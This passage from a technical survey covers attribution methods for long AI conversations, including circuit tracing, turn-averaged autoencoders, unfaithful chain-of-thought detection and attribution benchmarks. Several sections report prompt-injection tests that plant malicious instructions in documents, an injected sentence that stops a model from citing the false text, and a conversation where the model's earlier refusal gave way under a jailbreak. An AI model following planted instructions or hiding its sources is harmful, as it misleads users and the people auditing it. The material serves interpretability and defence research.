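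*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) tries to make attention easier to interpret by identifying the parts of the query and key vectors that carry particular kinds of information. It then calculates how much each part contributes to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how a team at Fudan University went further by training a sparse substitute for the attention layers. The resulting graphs have separate nodes for attention features. For each attention feature, Neuronpedia lists the features and pairs of features that led it to attend from one position to another. So far Neuronpedia offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the models that usually run agents.

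### Why long transcripts are difficult

The size of a graph depends on the number of active features, which grows with every token. At 235 features per token, as in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2,100-token ConFETTI conversation would have nearly 500,000 active features, and a 7,000-token TauBench conversation would have about 1.6 million.

A complete graph needs a backward pass for each active feature. A longer text has more active features, and each pass takes longer. The ConFETTI conversation has about 140 times as many tokens as the Aunt Sally prompt, so its complete graph would take at least 140², or roughly 20,000, times as much computation.

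The edges also take up memory. An edge can run only to a later layer, and only to the same or a later position. This rules out about three-quarters of all pairs but still leaves about 60 billion possible edges for the ConFETTI conversation. At four bytes each, they would need about 240 GB, three times the memory of a large GPU.

Ameisen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by starting at the output and repeatedly expanding the features that seem most influential so far. They stop after a set number of features and count everything unexplored as error. Expanding 5,000 features instead of 500,000 would require 99 per cent fewer backward passes. But the software might never expand a feature that looks weak early on, even if that feature leads back to the original source.

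Each graph also explains the prediction of only one token, and a reply may have hundreds. Much of the work can be reused across graphs, because the edges among features in turns 1 to 5 are the same for every token of turn 6. But each token still needs its own influence scores and pruning, and a person has to read each graph.

The choice of token to explain therefore matters. In a call to a refund tool, a graph for the tool's name would help explain the decision to pay, and a graph for the digits would help explain the amount. In the refund conversation, "68" is a better choice than "dollars", which the model could predict easily once it had written the number. Recursive attribution could shortlist earlier tokens to trace in the same way, such as "15" in the summary.

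### Tracing only some of the tokens

One workaround is to trace a few selected tokens in each sentence. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use this to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works on one sentence at a time:

1. Discard the tokens that the model was most certain about.
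2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative and let the model finish the sentence again.
3. Score the token by how much this changes the meaning of the sentence and the model's next predictions, with extra weight for tokens the model was uncertain about.
4. Keep the highest-scoring tokens, and trace the last of them back to the others.

A small neural network then condenses each sentence's graph into a single vector. The software compares these vectors with the model's ordinary internal vectors for the same sentences and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

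Shen and colleagues compared CIE-Scorer with CRV, an earlier method that traces every token. They ran both on Llama 3.1 8B, using a GPU with 80 GB of memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, one of logic puzzles and one of biomedical questions. CIE-Scorer traced 62 to 69 per cent fewer tokens and reduced peak memory by 48 to 55 per cent. On the two datasets that CRV could handle, CIE-Scorer took 68 and 47 per cent less time.

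Selecting tokens didn't make detection worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CIE-Scorer was 78 per cent accurate and CRV 68 per cent. CIE-Scorer's accuracy fell to 70 per cent when it selected tokens by uncertainty alone. Shen and colleagues don't report how long the reasoning was, but it came from single questions, not conversations.

This way of selecting tokens would work badly on the refund conversation. When the assistant copies "15 per cent" from the tool result into its summary, it probably predicts each token with near certainty, so the first step could discard the figure we want to trace.

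The method also restricts each graph to tokens in the same sentence. It then connects sentences by their order and the similarity of their vectors, so the connections don't show which sentence influenced which. The method might reveal that the assistant's explanation of a refund doesn't match its computation, but it couldn't trace the 68 dollars back to turn 3. To do that, it would have to select tokens from the whole transcript and allow edges between turns.

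### Tracing neurons directly

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether transcoders are necessary. They trace the model's own neurons, so they don't need to train a transcoder and they avoid the errors it introduces. They first replace the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones fitted to the prompt, then score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A single backward pass scores every neuron at every position.

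The test used sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form, and sparse autoencoder features required a similar number. It was important to measure the neurons before the MLP combines them into its output, because circuits built from the combined output were about 100 times larger.

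Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, both for interpretability and for making graphs, but they selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues select neurons by their influence on the output, and point out that the earlier work never tested this method. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither settles which units are easier for people to understand.

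In a second test, Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The software found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them with clear meanings. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to the features Anthropic had found in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

Using neurons solves only some of the problems of tracing a long conversation. The first scoring pass is manageable, but calculating the edges takes many more passes. Even with only the top 1,000 neurons, each example had up to 500,000 possible edges. The method keeps attention frozen, so like the original graphs, it can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. Arora and colleagues tested it only on single sentences and one-line questions.

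#### Grouping neurons automatically

A graph of several hundred neurons is still hard to read. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and promote the same outputs, then has a language model describe each group. In the Dallas example, the model's descriptions predicted the neurons' responses to input about as well as a human expert's did, and predicted their effects on the output better.

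ADAG's most realistic test used a 50-word message from an impatient user who has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes replied that the user should take all five. The researchers traced back from the last token before the assistant's reply in about 150 variants of the message, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. One group responded to "pills" and steered the model toward safe advice. Switching it off raised the share of harmful replies from 28 to 88 per cent. Another group responded to "ridiculous", the user's word for the assistant's earlier advice. Doubling its activity raised the share to 90 per cent. Both changes also made more of the replies incoherent.

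This result connects a word in a user's turn with a change in the assistant's behavior, which is the kind of link one would want to find in a conversation. However, it involved only one user message, with no tool results or earlier replies.

Another measurement suggests why longer texts would be harder to trace. Arora and colleagues took passages of 128 tokens and measured which input tokens had activated a random sample of neurons. The nearest eight tokens explained most of a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. A neuron active at the end of a conversation may therefore depend on text from several turns, and we can infer little from its position about where its information came from. Grouping neurons by function makes the graph smaller but doesn't separate that information by turn. Separating it would take something like one node per feature per turn.

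## Can circuit tracing use whole turns instead of tokens?

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) makes graphs of long conversations smaller by giving each turn a fixed number of features. The method averages the model's internal vectors over each turn and learns features of the averages.

### Averaging a turn

If xₜ is the model's vector at token t in some layer, the average over a turn T with |T| tokens is

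x̄ = (1 / |T|) Σ_{t ∈ T} xₜ

This average has the same number of entries as the vector for a single token, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder can process it. The encoder converts the vector to a short list of active features, and the decoder adds up the directions of those features to rebuild the vector:

enc(x̄) = BatchTopK(W_enc (x̄ − b_dec) + b_enc)

dec(z) = W_dec z + b_dec

BatchTopK keeps only the highest feature scores in a batch of examples, leaving an average of k active features per example. Training fits the matrices W and offsets b by minimising the squared error ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖².

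Der and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations. Their autoencoders had 32,768 features, with k = 128. One pass through 1.58 million turns took about an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs.

Averaging keeps what many tokens in a turn share, such as its topic or tone, and mostly removes what is specific to one token. Suppose a friendly tone adds 1 along some direction at each of 100 tokens, while the percentage "15" adds 5 along another direction at a single token. In the average, the tone still has a strength of 1, but the percentage has a strength of only 0.05. The encoder keeps only about 128 features, so it may drop the percentage.

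*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes detectors that address this dilution by using the highest token score instead of a weighted average, so that a short harmful passage in a long context still stands out. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also notes that averaging causes dilution, but adds that the maximum is more sensitive to outliers.

### What the features describe

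In one of Der and colleagues' examples, an assistant states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. Claude, which wrote the feature descriptions, labelled one of the active turn-averaged features as incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The per-token features covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake. The label may be too specific, though, because if models usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature that responds to the puzzle itself would get the same description. Testing the feature on correct answers to the same puzzles would show whether it responds to the error.

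Der and colleagues also tested the features on 2,000 turns. A judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) was given only the descriptions of a turn's active features and had to pick that turn out of ten. It picked correctly 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with per-token features ranked by their highest activation in the turn. When the judge instead had to choose which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list over the same per-token list in 80 per cent of comparisons. However, its choices were close to chance when the researchers supplied the opening of its reply.

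The 74 per cent is a concern for tracing a conversation because the nine wrong options were random turns, whereas turns in the same conversation are often about the same thing. In the refund conversation, turns 3, 4 and 6 would probably share most of their features.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, found independent evidence that averaging leads to more general features. They averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens in ordinary text. Of 1,000 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, 35 per cent represented a high-level concept with averaging, compared with 17 per cent at the token level. One feature detected 66 per cent of passages where someone abandons a plan, even without cue words such as "wait", while token-level features detected under 5 per cent. But an average still contains traces of wording and formatting, which the autoencoder has to reproduce,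 so they also trained a version that predicts the average of a neighbouring passage.

### Learning both kinds of feature

Der and colleagues' nested autoencoder learns turn-level and token-level features together. All 32,768 features have to reconstruct each token's vector, and the first half of them must also reconstruct the turn's average without help from the rest:

loss = Σₜ ‖dec(enc(xₜ)) − xₜ‖² + λ ‖dec_h(enc_h(x̄)) − x̄‖²

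The subscript h means that only the first half of the features are used, and λ, which Der and colleagues set to 1, controls the weight of the average.

They also tried separate autoencoders for the average x̄ and for each token's difference from it, xₜ − x̄. This doesn't work for circuit tracing because a turn-level feature can't influence any token-level feature. If a turn-level feature adds a vector v to every token, the average also changes by v, so each difference stays the same: (xₜ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xₜ − x̄.

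The table shows the reconstruction errors, where 0 is perfect and 1 is what an autoencoder would get by always returning zero.

| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate autoencoders | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested autoencoder is nearly as good as each specialised autoencoder at its own task. However, when Der and colleagues summed each feature's activations over a turn and kept the 128 features with the highest totals, about 99 per cent of those came from the turn-level half. The nested autoencoder also has token-level features, such as one for "15", but they would rarely make the top 128.

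### Edges between turns

An edge in a turn-level graph connects a feature A in one turn with a feature B in a later layer, in the same turn or a later one. Its weight is

W(A→B) = (1 / |T_A|) Σ_{t ∈ T_A} a_{A,t} (d_A · gₜ)

gₜ = (1 / |T_B|) Σ_{s ∈ T_B} (∂h_s / ∂hₜ)ᵀ d_B

Here hₜ is the model's vector at token t in A's layer, h_s is its vector at token s in B's layer, and d_A and d_B are the directions of the two features. The gradient gₜ measures how sensitive B's average score is to a small change at token t, so d_A · gₜ is the effect on B of a small push along A's direction at that token. The formula multiplies this by a_{A,t}, which is how strongly A is active at token t. It then averages over the tokens of A's turn so that a turn doesn't get larger edges just for being long.

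With per-token and nested features, the activation a_{A,t} varies from token to token. A turn-averaged feature has one activation for the whole turn, so its edge is that activation multiplied by the average of d_A · gₜ.

This difference can matter a lot. Suppose a turn has four tokens, and a feature for percentages has an activation of 8 at "15" and 0 elsewhere. Raising the feature's activation by 1 changes B by 0.3 at "15", by 0.1 at the next token and by 0 at the other two. The per-token edge is (8 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.6. A turn-averaged version of the feature might have an activation of 2, the mean, at all four tokens. Its edge is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. This edge is smaller because averaging spreads the activation over tokens where the feature has little or no effect on B.

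The problem gets worse as the turn gets longer. If a feature is active in only m of a turn's n tokens, and B is sensitive only to those m, the per-token edge is proportional to m/n and the turn-averaged edge to (m/n)². Suppose the 15 per cent clause has 10 tokens, and unrelated policy text lengthens the shop's reply from 100 to 1,000 tokens. The per-token edge becomes 10 times smaller and the turn-averaged edge 100 times smaller, even if the model uses the clause as before. Splitting a long tool result into paragraphs would reduce this effect, and the method allows this because it accepts any span of tokens.

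#### How much smaller the graph is

Der and colleagues trained autoencoders for four layers (6, 11, 16 and 21). For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, the number of possible feature nodes is

per turn: 10 turns × 4 layers × 128 features = 5,120

per token: 250 tokens × 4 layers × 128 features = 128,000

The ratio of 25 is the average number of tokens per turn, so grouping by turn reduces the node count more when turns are longer. A 7,000-token conversation, the TauBench average, would have about 3.6 million per-token nodes. If it had 30 turns, the turn-level graph would have 15,360 nodes.

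Per-token features can also produce a small graph if the software combines each feature's activity over a turn into a single node. Der and colleagues did this for their comparisons, so all three kinds of autoencoder had one node per feature per turn. A small graph therefore doesn't require averaging before training, which changes what the features represent.

### Which paragraph of a system prompt mattered?

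The first test of the graphs used an invented system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction. Der and colleagues treated each paragraph as a turn and had Claude write eight queries, each aimed at one paragraph. For each query, they measured the targeted paragraph's share of the attribution to the whole system prompt, then compared it with the same paragraph's share when the query was a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader.

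| Query | Relevant instruction | Neutral share | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and creator | Identity | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| A user who feels hopeless | Give a crisis line | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| 347 × 28 | Show the working | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| The coming election | Avoid politics | 8.5% | 0.6 |
| Olympics in August 2025 | State the knowledge cut-off | 5.1% | 0.5 |
| A carbonara recipe | Decline cooking questions | 9.1% | 0.5 |
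| A sonnet about the sea | Offer a haiku | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Fish near coral reefs | Give expert detail on marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 |

The relevant paragraph's share rose in all eight comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same neutral run, so the result is weaker evidence than the 1-in-256 chance of eight independent shares all rising if each were equally likely to rise or fall. The eight paragraphs had 73.5 per cent of the attribution in the neutral run, and no query targeted the other four. If the neutral request gave those four an unusually large share, almost any ordinary question could raise the shares of the eight. A better control would be to test whether the paragraph on showing working gains more from the multiplication query than from the sonnet query.

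The increases are also too small to identify the relevant paragraph from a single run. The multiplication raised its paragraph's share to 7.0 per cent, far below the identity paragraph's 20.2 per cent in the neutral run. Unless the identity paragraph's share fell sharply, ranking paragraphs by share would put it above the relevant one. A developer investigating a real conversation would therefore need a neutral run for comparison, and the choice of neutral request could affect the result.

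The test also doesn't show an advantage for averaging. The increases were about the same with per-token features (0.4 to 1.9 points) as with turn-averaged ones (0.3 to 1.8 points). Removing each paragraph and checking whether the reply changed would have been a stronger test, because it would show whether the instruction had any effect. If the model wrote the sonnet without offering a haiku, the haiku paragraph may not deserve a larger share.

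### A conversation that broke down

Der and colleagues also traced a real 14-turn conversation in which the assistant first refused a user's requests, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The complete graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. With 128 features per turn in each of four layers, features account for 7,168 of the nodes. The other 71 are probably one error node per turn in each layer (56), one input node per turn (14) and one output node.

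The number of edges is close to the maximum of 10.3 million. That maximum is the product of 105 ways to choose a source turn and the same or a later target turn, 6 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and 128² pairs of features for each combination. Pruning at the usual settings left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.

That is still far too many to read. Der and colleagues started from the final output and followed the strongest edges back by hand, grouping similar features as they went. They arrived at this chain:

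| Layer | What the feature represents, according to its description |
|---|---|
| 21 | Repetitive or degenerate text |
| 16 | Jailbreak prompts (attempts to override a model's safety rules) |
| 11 | Nuclear weapons design and history |
| 6 | AI safety disclaimers |

The features in layers 6 and 11 were in earlier turns. The chain suggests that the breakdown occurred partly because the model had detected an attack on its safety rules from the preceding context. With per-token features, the trace led instead to features for chemical compound names and the JSON data format, which don't plausibly explain repetitive text. Der and colleagues report that the per-token autoencoder had no feature specifically for adversarial prompts.

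The comparison is weaker than it looks because the gap in this graph may be specific to the layer or the training run. In a separate experiment with layer 19, per-token autoencoders did learn several features for jailbroken personas and jailbreak prompts.

People also made the choices that produced the chain. With 110,000 edges, a researcher can probably find more than one route that makes sense, and is more likely to follow a route with sensible labels. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of a model's behavior their hand-picked subgraphs explain, because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. A direct test of this chain would be to suppress the jailbreak feature and check whether the model still repeats itself.

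A turn-level graph also can't separate the start of a reply from its continuation. Once a model has repeated a sentence several times, the repetition makes another copy more likely. The final turn's average mixes the tokens where the repetition began with the tokens that continued it, so the graph can't show whether the jailbreak feature influenced both stages or only one.

As with token-level graphs, explaining why the assistant gave in after first refusing would take another graph, with the first compliant reply as the target. Tracing recursively like this is much more practical when each graph has a few thousand nodes instead of millions.

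### Checking the edges

To test whether edge weights predict the effects of real changes, Der and colleagues intervened on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. For each conversation, they built one graph for each of the three kinds of feature and took the 40 strongest edges between layers from each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. In each intervention, they added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's score.

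In every graph, the change had the predicted sign for at least 95 per cent of the edges. The size of the change also correlated with the edge weight. Per-token features had the highest rank correlations, nested features had the highest linear correlations, and turn-averaged features scored lower on both. All the correlations fell as conversations got longer, probably because the linear approximation leaves out more of what happens in a longer text.

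A perfect correlation wasn't possible in this test, even if the approximation were exact. The test pushes every feature by the same amount, but the edge weight also depends on the source feature's activation. If two features have the same effect per unit but activations of 10 and 1, their edge weights differ by a factor of ten while the measured changes are the same. So the correlations partly reflect the design of the test. The signs are better evidence about the approximation, though only for the strongest edges.

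The interventions measured each target feature's score before the autoencoder selects which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single features from five pairs of token-level autoencoders on small models and found that this selection changed in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. An ordinary graph keeps the original selection, so it misses these changes. In one pair, its predictions of the new activations had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Applying the selection rule again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121.

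It is less clear whether this matters for explaining an output. When Li fed the improved predictions back into the model, they predicted the model's choice between verb forms less well than the ordinary graph's predictions did.

#### How much the features account for

Two other scores measure how much of the computation goes through features instead of error nodes. Completeness is the share of important nodes' direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. Replacement is the share of influence that travels from the input to the output without passing through any error node. If a route has four steps and each node gets 90 per cent of its input from features, completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, giving each layer a separate transcoder lowered completeness only from 0.80 to 0.78, but replacement from 0.61 to 0.37.

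On the same 300 conversations, nested features scored highest on both measures, followed by per-token features and then turn-averaged features, regardless of the number of turns. The nested version did best even though it reconstructs single tokens slightly less accurately than the per-token version. It therefore looks like a better choice for attribution than the purely turn-averaged autoencoder used in the 14-turn case. Turn-averaged features probably came last because averaging discards details that the model's computation depends on.

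Both scores rose as conversations got longer, and Der and colleagues leave open why. The graphs of longer conversations aren't necessarily more accurate, because their correlations with real interventions fell. More of the influence in a graph can pass through named features even while the estimates of that influence get worse.

### From short chats to agent runs

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a short account of this work and describes the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. The model had seven billion parameters, and the graphs covered four of its layers. The systematic tests went up to six turns, and the 14-turn conversation was a single case. None of the tests included tool results.

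Adding tool results may require new training. Autoencoders trained only on assistant turns reconstructed user turns 1.5 to 3 times less accurately. In layer 21, the error was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both kinds of turn reduced the error on user turns to 0.101. Tool results often consist of codes, tables and menus, which resemble an assistant's prose even less, so an autoencoder not trained on them would probably represent them poorly.

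A turn-level graph could be a first step for the refund conversation. It might show that a feature for shop policies in turn 3 influenced similar features in turn 4 and then the answer, without distinguishing the 15 per cent clause from the 30-day limit. A researcher could then build a token-level graph of the turns that mattered. If those turns had 150 tokens, the same four layers would give at most 76,800 feature nodes. But if averaging diluted the clause so much that turn 3 seemed unimportant, the researcher would leave out the turn that contains the policy.

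## How can an attribution be checked?

An attribution can look convincing even if it leaves out an earlier turn that the model relied on. Researchers can't directly observe which text a model relied on, so they test attributions indirectly. Der and colleagues tested graph edges by perturbing features, and *Causal Agent Replay* used synthetic runs with a known cause. Most evaluations instead remove the sources that a method names, plant a text whose effect is known, or compare the method's answers with labels. A newer kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

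### Removing the top-ranked sources

If a method has found the right sources, removing them should make the answer less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure this with the top-k log-probability drop:

drop = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without the k highest-scoring sources)

Here y is the target span and C is all the text before it. A larger drop means the method picked sources with more influence on the answer.

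The result depends on k, the number of top-ranked turns removed. In the example of the repeated 15 per cent, removing either the tool result or the summary lowers the probability of "68 dollars" from 0.90 to 0.88, a drop in log probability of 0.02. Removing both lowers it to 0.10, a drop of 2.20. A method that ranks these two turns first therefore looks very poor at k = 1 and very good at k = 2.

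It also helps to measure the effect of removing random text. In one comparison in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), removing the three segments that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the average log-likelihood of the response by 0.80, while removing three random segments lowered it by 0.11. In another, the drops were 0.72 and 0.27. Random removal therefore had about 14% of the effect of removing the top-ranked segments in the first comparison and about 38% in the second.

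The log-probability drop tests only the top of a ranking. To test all the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They remove many random sets of sources and record the probability of the original answer each time. They then add up the method's scores for the sources that remained, which gives a predicted effect for each set:

LDS = ρ(actual probabilities, predicted effects)

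The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Very different scores can get the same LDS, because it ignores the size of the effects. In the two-turn example, the Shapley value of each turn is 0.40, which predicts 0 with neither turn present, 0.40 with one and 0.80 with both. The leave-one-out score of each turn is 0.02, which predicts 0, 0.02 and 0.04. Both sets of predictions have the same order as the actual probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.90, so both methods get a perfect LDS. But removing both turns lowers the probability by 0.80, while the leave-one-out scores predict a drop of only 0.04.

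Both measures favor methods that use removal. Leave-one-out is guaranteed to get the best possible drop at k = 1, because it has already tried removing each source. ContextCite learns its scores from random removals, and the LDS then tests them on more random removals. AT2 also learned its coefficients by predicting the effects of removal. If a model reacts strangely to a transcript with half its sentences missing, these methods can learn that reaction and score well for predicting it. A method that doesn't use removal would score lower, even if it had correctly identified what the model used in the complete transcript.

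Deletion tests also hold the later turns fixed, which puts recursive methods at a disadvantage. A method may correctly trace "68 dollars" through the summary to the policy in turn 3. But if the test removes turn 3 and leaves the summary, the probability of "68 dollars" hardly changes, and the method appears wrong.

### Planting a text with a known effect

Researchers can also test a method on errors whose cause they already know. They insert a text that makes the model give a particular wrong answer, then check whether the method finds that text. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns errors in the context that agents receive, similarly uses simulated runs, because production logs don't record which step introduced an error and labelling them by hand is expensive and subjective.

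The TracLLM and AttnTrace evaluations plant malicious instructions in long documents and false texts in search results. A method's performance can depend heavily on the test. No method can beat leave-one-out on the log-probability drop at k = 1, but leave-one-out found only 13 per cent of the planted passages in the MuSiQue documents, because each instruction appeared five times. ContextCite found 60 per cent, using 500 removals per answer instead of its usual 64.

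The number of planted copies also affects the scores. Each method reports five texts, so a method that finds all of the malicious texts still has a precision of only 0.6 if there are three of them. When Wang and colleagues planted one false text per question, TracLLM had a precision of only 0.18 but a recall of 0.92, compared with a recall of 0.78 for testing each passage by itself. With five false texts, the recalls were 0.83 and 0.80, so repeating the planted text reduced TracLLM's measured lead in recall from 0.14 to 0.03.

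Wang and colleagues also removed the five texts that TracLLM ranked highest and had the model answer again. The table shows how often the model's response contained the attacker's wrong answer when each question had three planted texts or instructions.

| Data | No attack | With planted text | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | 0% | 88% | 0% |
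| Natural Questions | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS MARCO | 9% | 39% | 16% |

This is better evidence than a fall in log-probability because the model writes a new answer and the test checks whether the content has changed. In most rows, removing the identified texts brings the rate of wrong answers almost back to normal. On MS MARCO the rate stays at 16 per cent, compared with 9 per cent without an attack, so TracLLM probably missed some texts that mattered.

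The first column shows that a planted text isn't always the cause of the attacker's answer. On HotpotQA, the model gave that answer 17 per cent of the time without any attack. Up to a quarter of the wrong answers under attack might therefore have occurred anyway, but the test still counts the planted texts as their cause.

Planted texts can also show whether an attacker could mislead the attribution method itself. One simple method is to ask a model to cite the passages that support its answer. With GPT-4o, this method had a precision of 0.88 on Natural Questions. Precision fell to 0.50 when Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each false text telling the model not to cite it.

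A method that works well on planted texts may do poorly on conversations. AttnTrace, which Wang and colleagues found highly precise on planted texts, was the least accurate of five flat methods at linking turns on ConFETTI. A planted instruction usually affects the answer directly, but in a conversation the assistant may have repeated the source's content in several replies, and the method has to find those replies as well as the source.

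### Labelling real conversations

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark, MTCABench, to test methods on such cases. It contains 3,970 target spans in 685 conversations. Each target has a reference graph of the earlier turns it depends on, traced back to where the information entered the conversation.

| | ConFETTI | TauBench |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 109 | 576 |
| Targets | 683 | 3,287 |
| Average turns per conversation | 16.8 | 27.3 |
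| Average length of the longest chain, in links | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Longest chain in any graph, in links | 12 | 17 |
| Chained targets | 85% | 92% |
| Targets with several sources | 30% | 73% |
| False or unsupported targets | 8.5% | 1.5% |

A direct target depends only on turns that have no earlier sources, while a chained target depends on at least one turn that has them. Either kind can have several sources or be a hallucination, meaning a statement that is false or unsupported by the conversation.

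GPT-5.4 chose the targets under instructions to favor specific facts that it could trace to an earlier turn, such as dates, amounts and order numbers. The benchmark is therefore less informative about vaguer statements or decisions that rest on the conversation as a whole. Tang and colleagues also edited some conversations to make the labels possible. They added a missing year or month to the user's message in 86 of ConFETTI's 506 function-calling turns, because someone had mentioned a date without the year that the expected tool call included.

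Four OpenAI models then drew a graph for every target. The final instructions were to include a turn if it supplied a value or determined which of several options the assistant used, and to leave out a turn that only stated a general goal, such as wanting to update an address.

Under one of the rules, when a statement repeats the agent's own policy, such as a refund window, the benchmark labels no source for that policy because the recorded conversation doesn't include it. If the agent in the refund conversation took the 15 per cent from its standing instructions, the labels would omit the text that influenced it.

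#### How reliable are the labels?

An automatic check found at least one defect in 18.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's original graphs. Some graphs quoted text that wasn't in the cited turn, and some showed a turn depending on a later one. The other three models worked from improved instructions. Tang and colleagues then chose a graph for each target by majority vote, preferring graphs whose turns exactly matched those in at least one other model's graph. They took the first such graph that passed the check, so none of the released graphs has these defects.

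The vote compares only the turns in the graphs, not the links between them. Two models could identify the same turns but different dependencies between them, and the vote would still count this as agreement. It therefore provides weaker support for the links than for the turns, although the F1 for links is the benchmark's main measure of structure.

The three later models agreed closely on the turns, with an average F1 of 0.91 to 0.93 between any two. But they came from the same company and had the same instructions, so they may have made the same mistakes.

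Three of the paper's authors reviewed GPT-5.4's graphs for 100 targets and judged 95 per cent to be correct or to have only minor issues. All three gave the same verdict on 64 graphs, and most of their disagreements were about whether a graph was correct or had a minor issue. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.97 after they resolved these disagreements, so it doesn't show that they would have agreed so closely when working separately.

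This review also came before the vote, so it covered an earlier set of graphs, not the ones in the released benchmark. No person drew a graph from scratch, but one author later reviewed the hardest cases. These were 52 targets, including all 44 on which no two of the later models had sufficiently similar graphs. For each target, the author compared the four candidate graphs without knowing which model had drawn each one.

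#### Four ways to score a graph

Most of the benchmark's measures are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference graph for "68 dollars" links turn 6 to the summary in turn 4 and the customer's remark in turn 5. It also links turn 4 to the tool result in turn 3, turn 3 to the request in turn 2, and turn 2 to the order number in turn 1. An attribution method returns turns 1, 4 and 5 and links each directly to turn 6.

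| Measure | What it compares | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge F1 | Links between turns | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.50 |
| Node F1 | Supporting turns, however connected | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 |
| Source recall | Turns where the chains end | | 2/2 | 1.00 |

The method gets full marks for source recall even though it missed the shop's policy.

Span F1 measures how well the method finds the right words within each turn. If the reference quotes eight words and the method returns a 40-word passage that contains them, precision is 8/40, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. The benchmark averages this score over all turns with reference quotations and gives a zero for every turn that the method missed. Recursive attention with Llama 3.1 had a node F1 of 81 per cent on ConFETTI but a span F1 of 47 per cent, so it was much better at finding the right turn than the right passage.

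### What the labels establish

The labels record where a statement's content appears earlier in the text. The instructions define a dependency as a turn that was causally necessary, but the labelling models identified these turns by reading. They didn't change the turn and rerun the agent to see whether the statement would change.

Tang and colleagues took 19 false statements from ConFETTI and corrected them by hand. In one, the assistant had given the end of an appointment as 2:00 PM, and they changed it to 2:00 AM, the time in the tool result. Averaged attention then identified the direct evidence for the corrected statements with an F1 of 0.90. But the corrections weren't part of the original replies, so the method had found text that supported the statements, not text that had caused the model to write them.

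Recursive text similarity found most of the original turns on ConFETTI without using the model's internals, so high source recall doesn't show that a method has detected what happened inside the model.

Some evidence suggests that the labels also reflect influence. ContextCite scores sources by the effect of removing them, and its recursive version had an average edge F1 of 66 per cent on ConFETTI, close to averaged attention's 70. On TauBench, it scored higher than averaged attention with two of the four models. So the sources that a model needs to predict a statement often match the labelled ones. A more direct check would be to change a sample of the labelled sources, regenerate the later turns, and see how often the target changes.

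The labels for LMLineage have a similar limitation. With help from a language model, Hou and colleagues labelled each sentence as coming from a web page or from the answering model's own knowledge. Reading the pages can show that none of them contains a statement, but if one does, and the model might already have known the statement, reading can't show that the model took it from the page. Hou and colleagues also made the labels for one model's answers and then used them to score the answers of three other models.

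### When one model reads another's conversation

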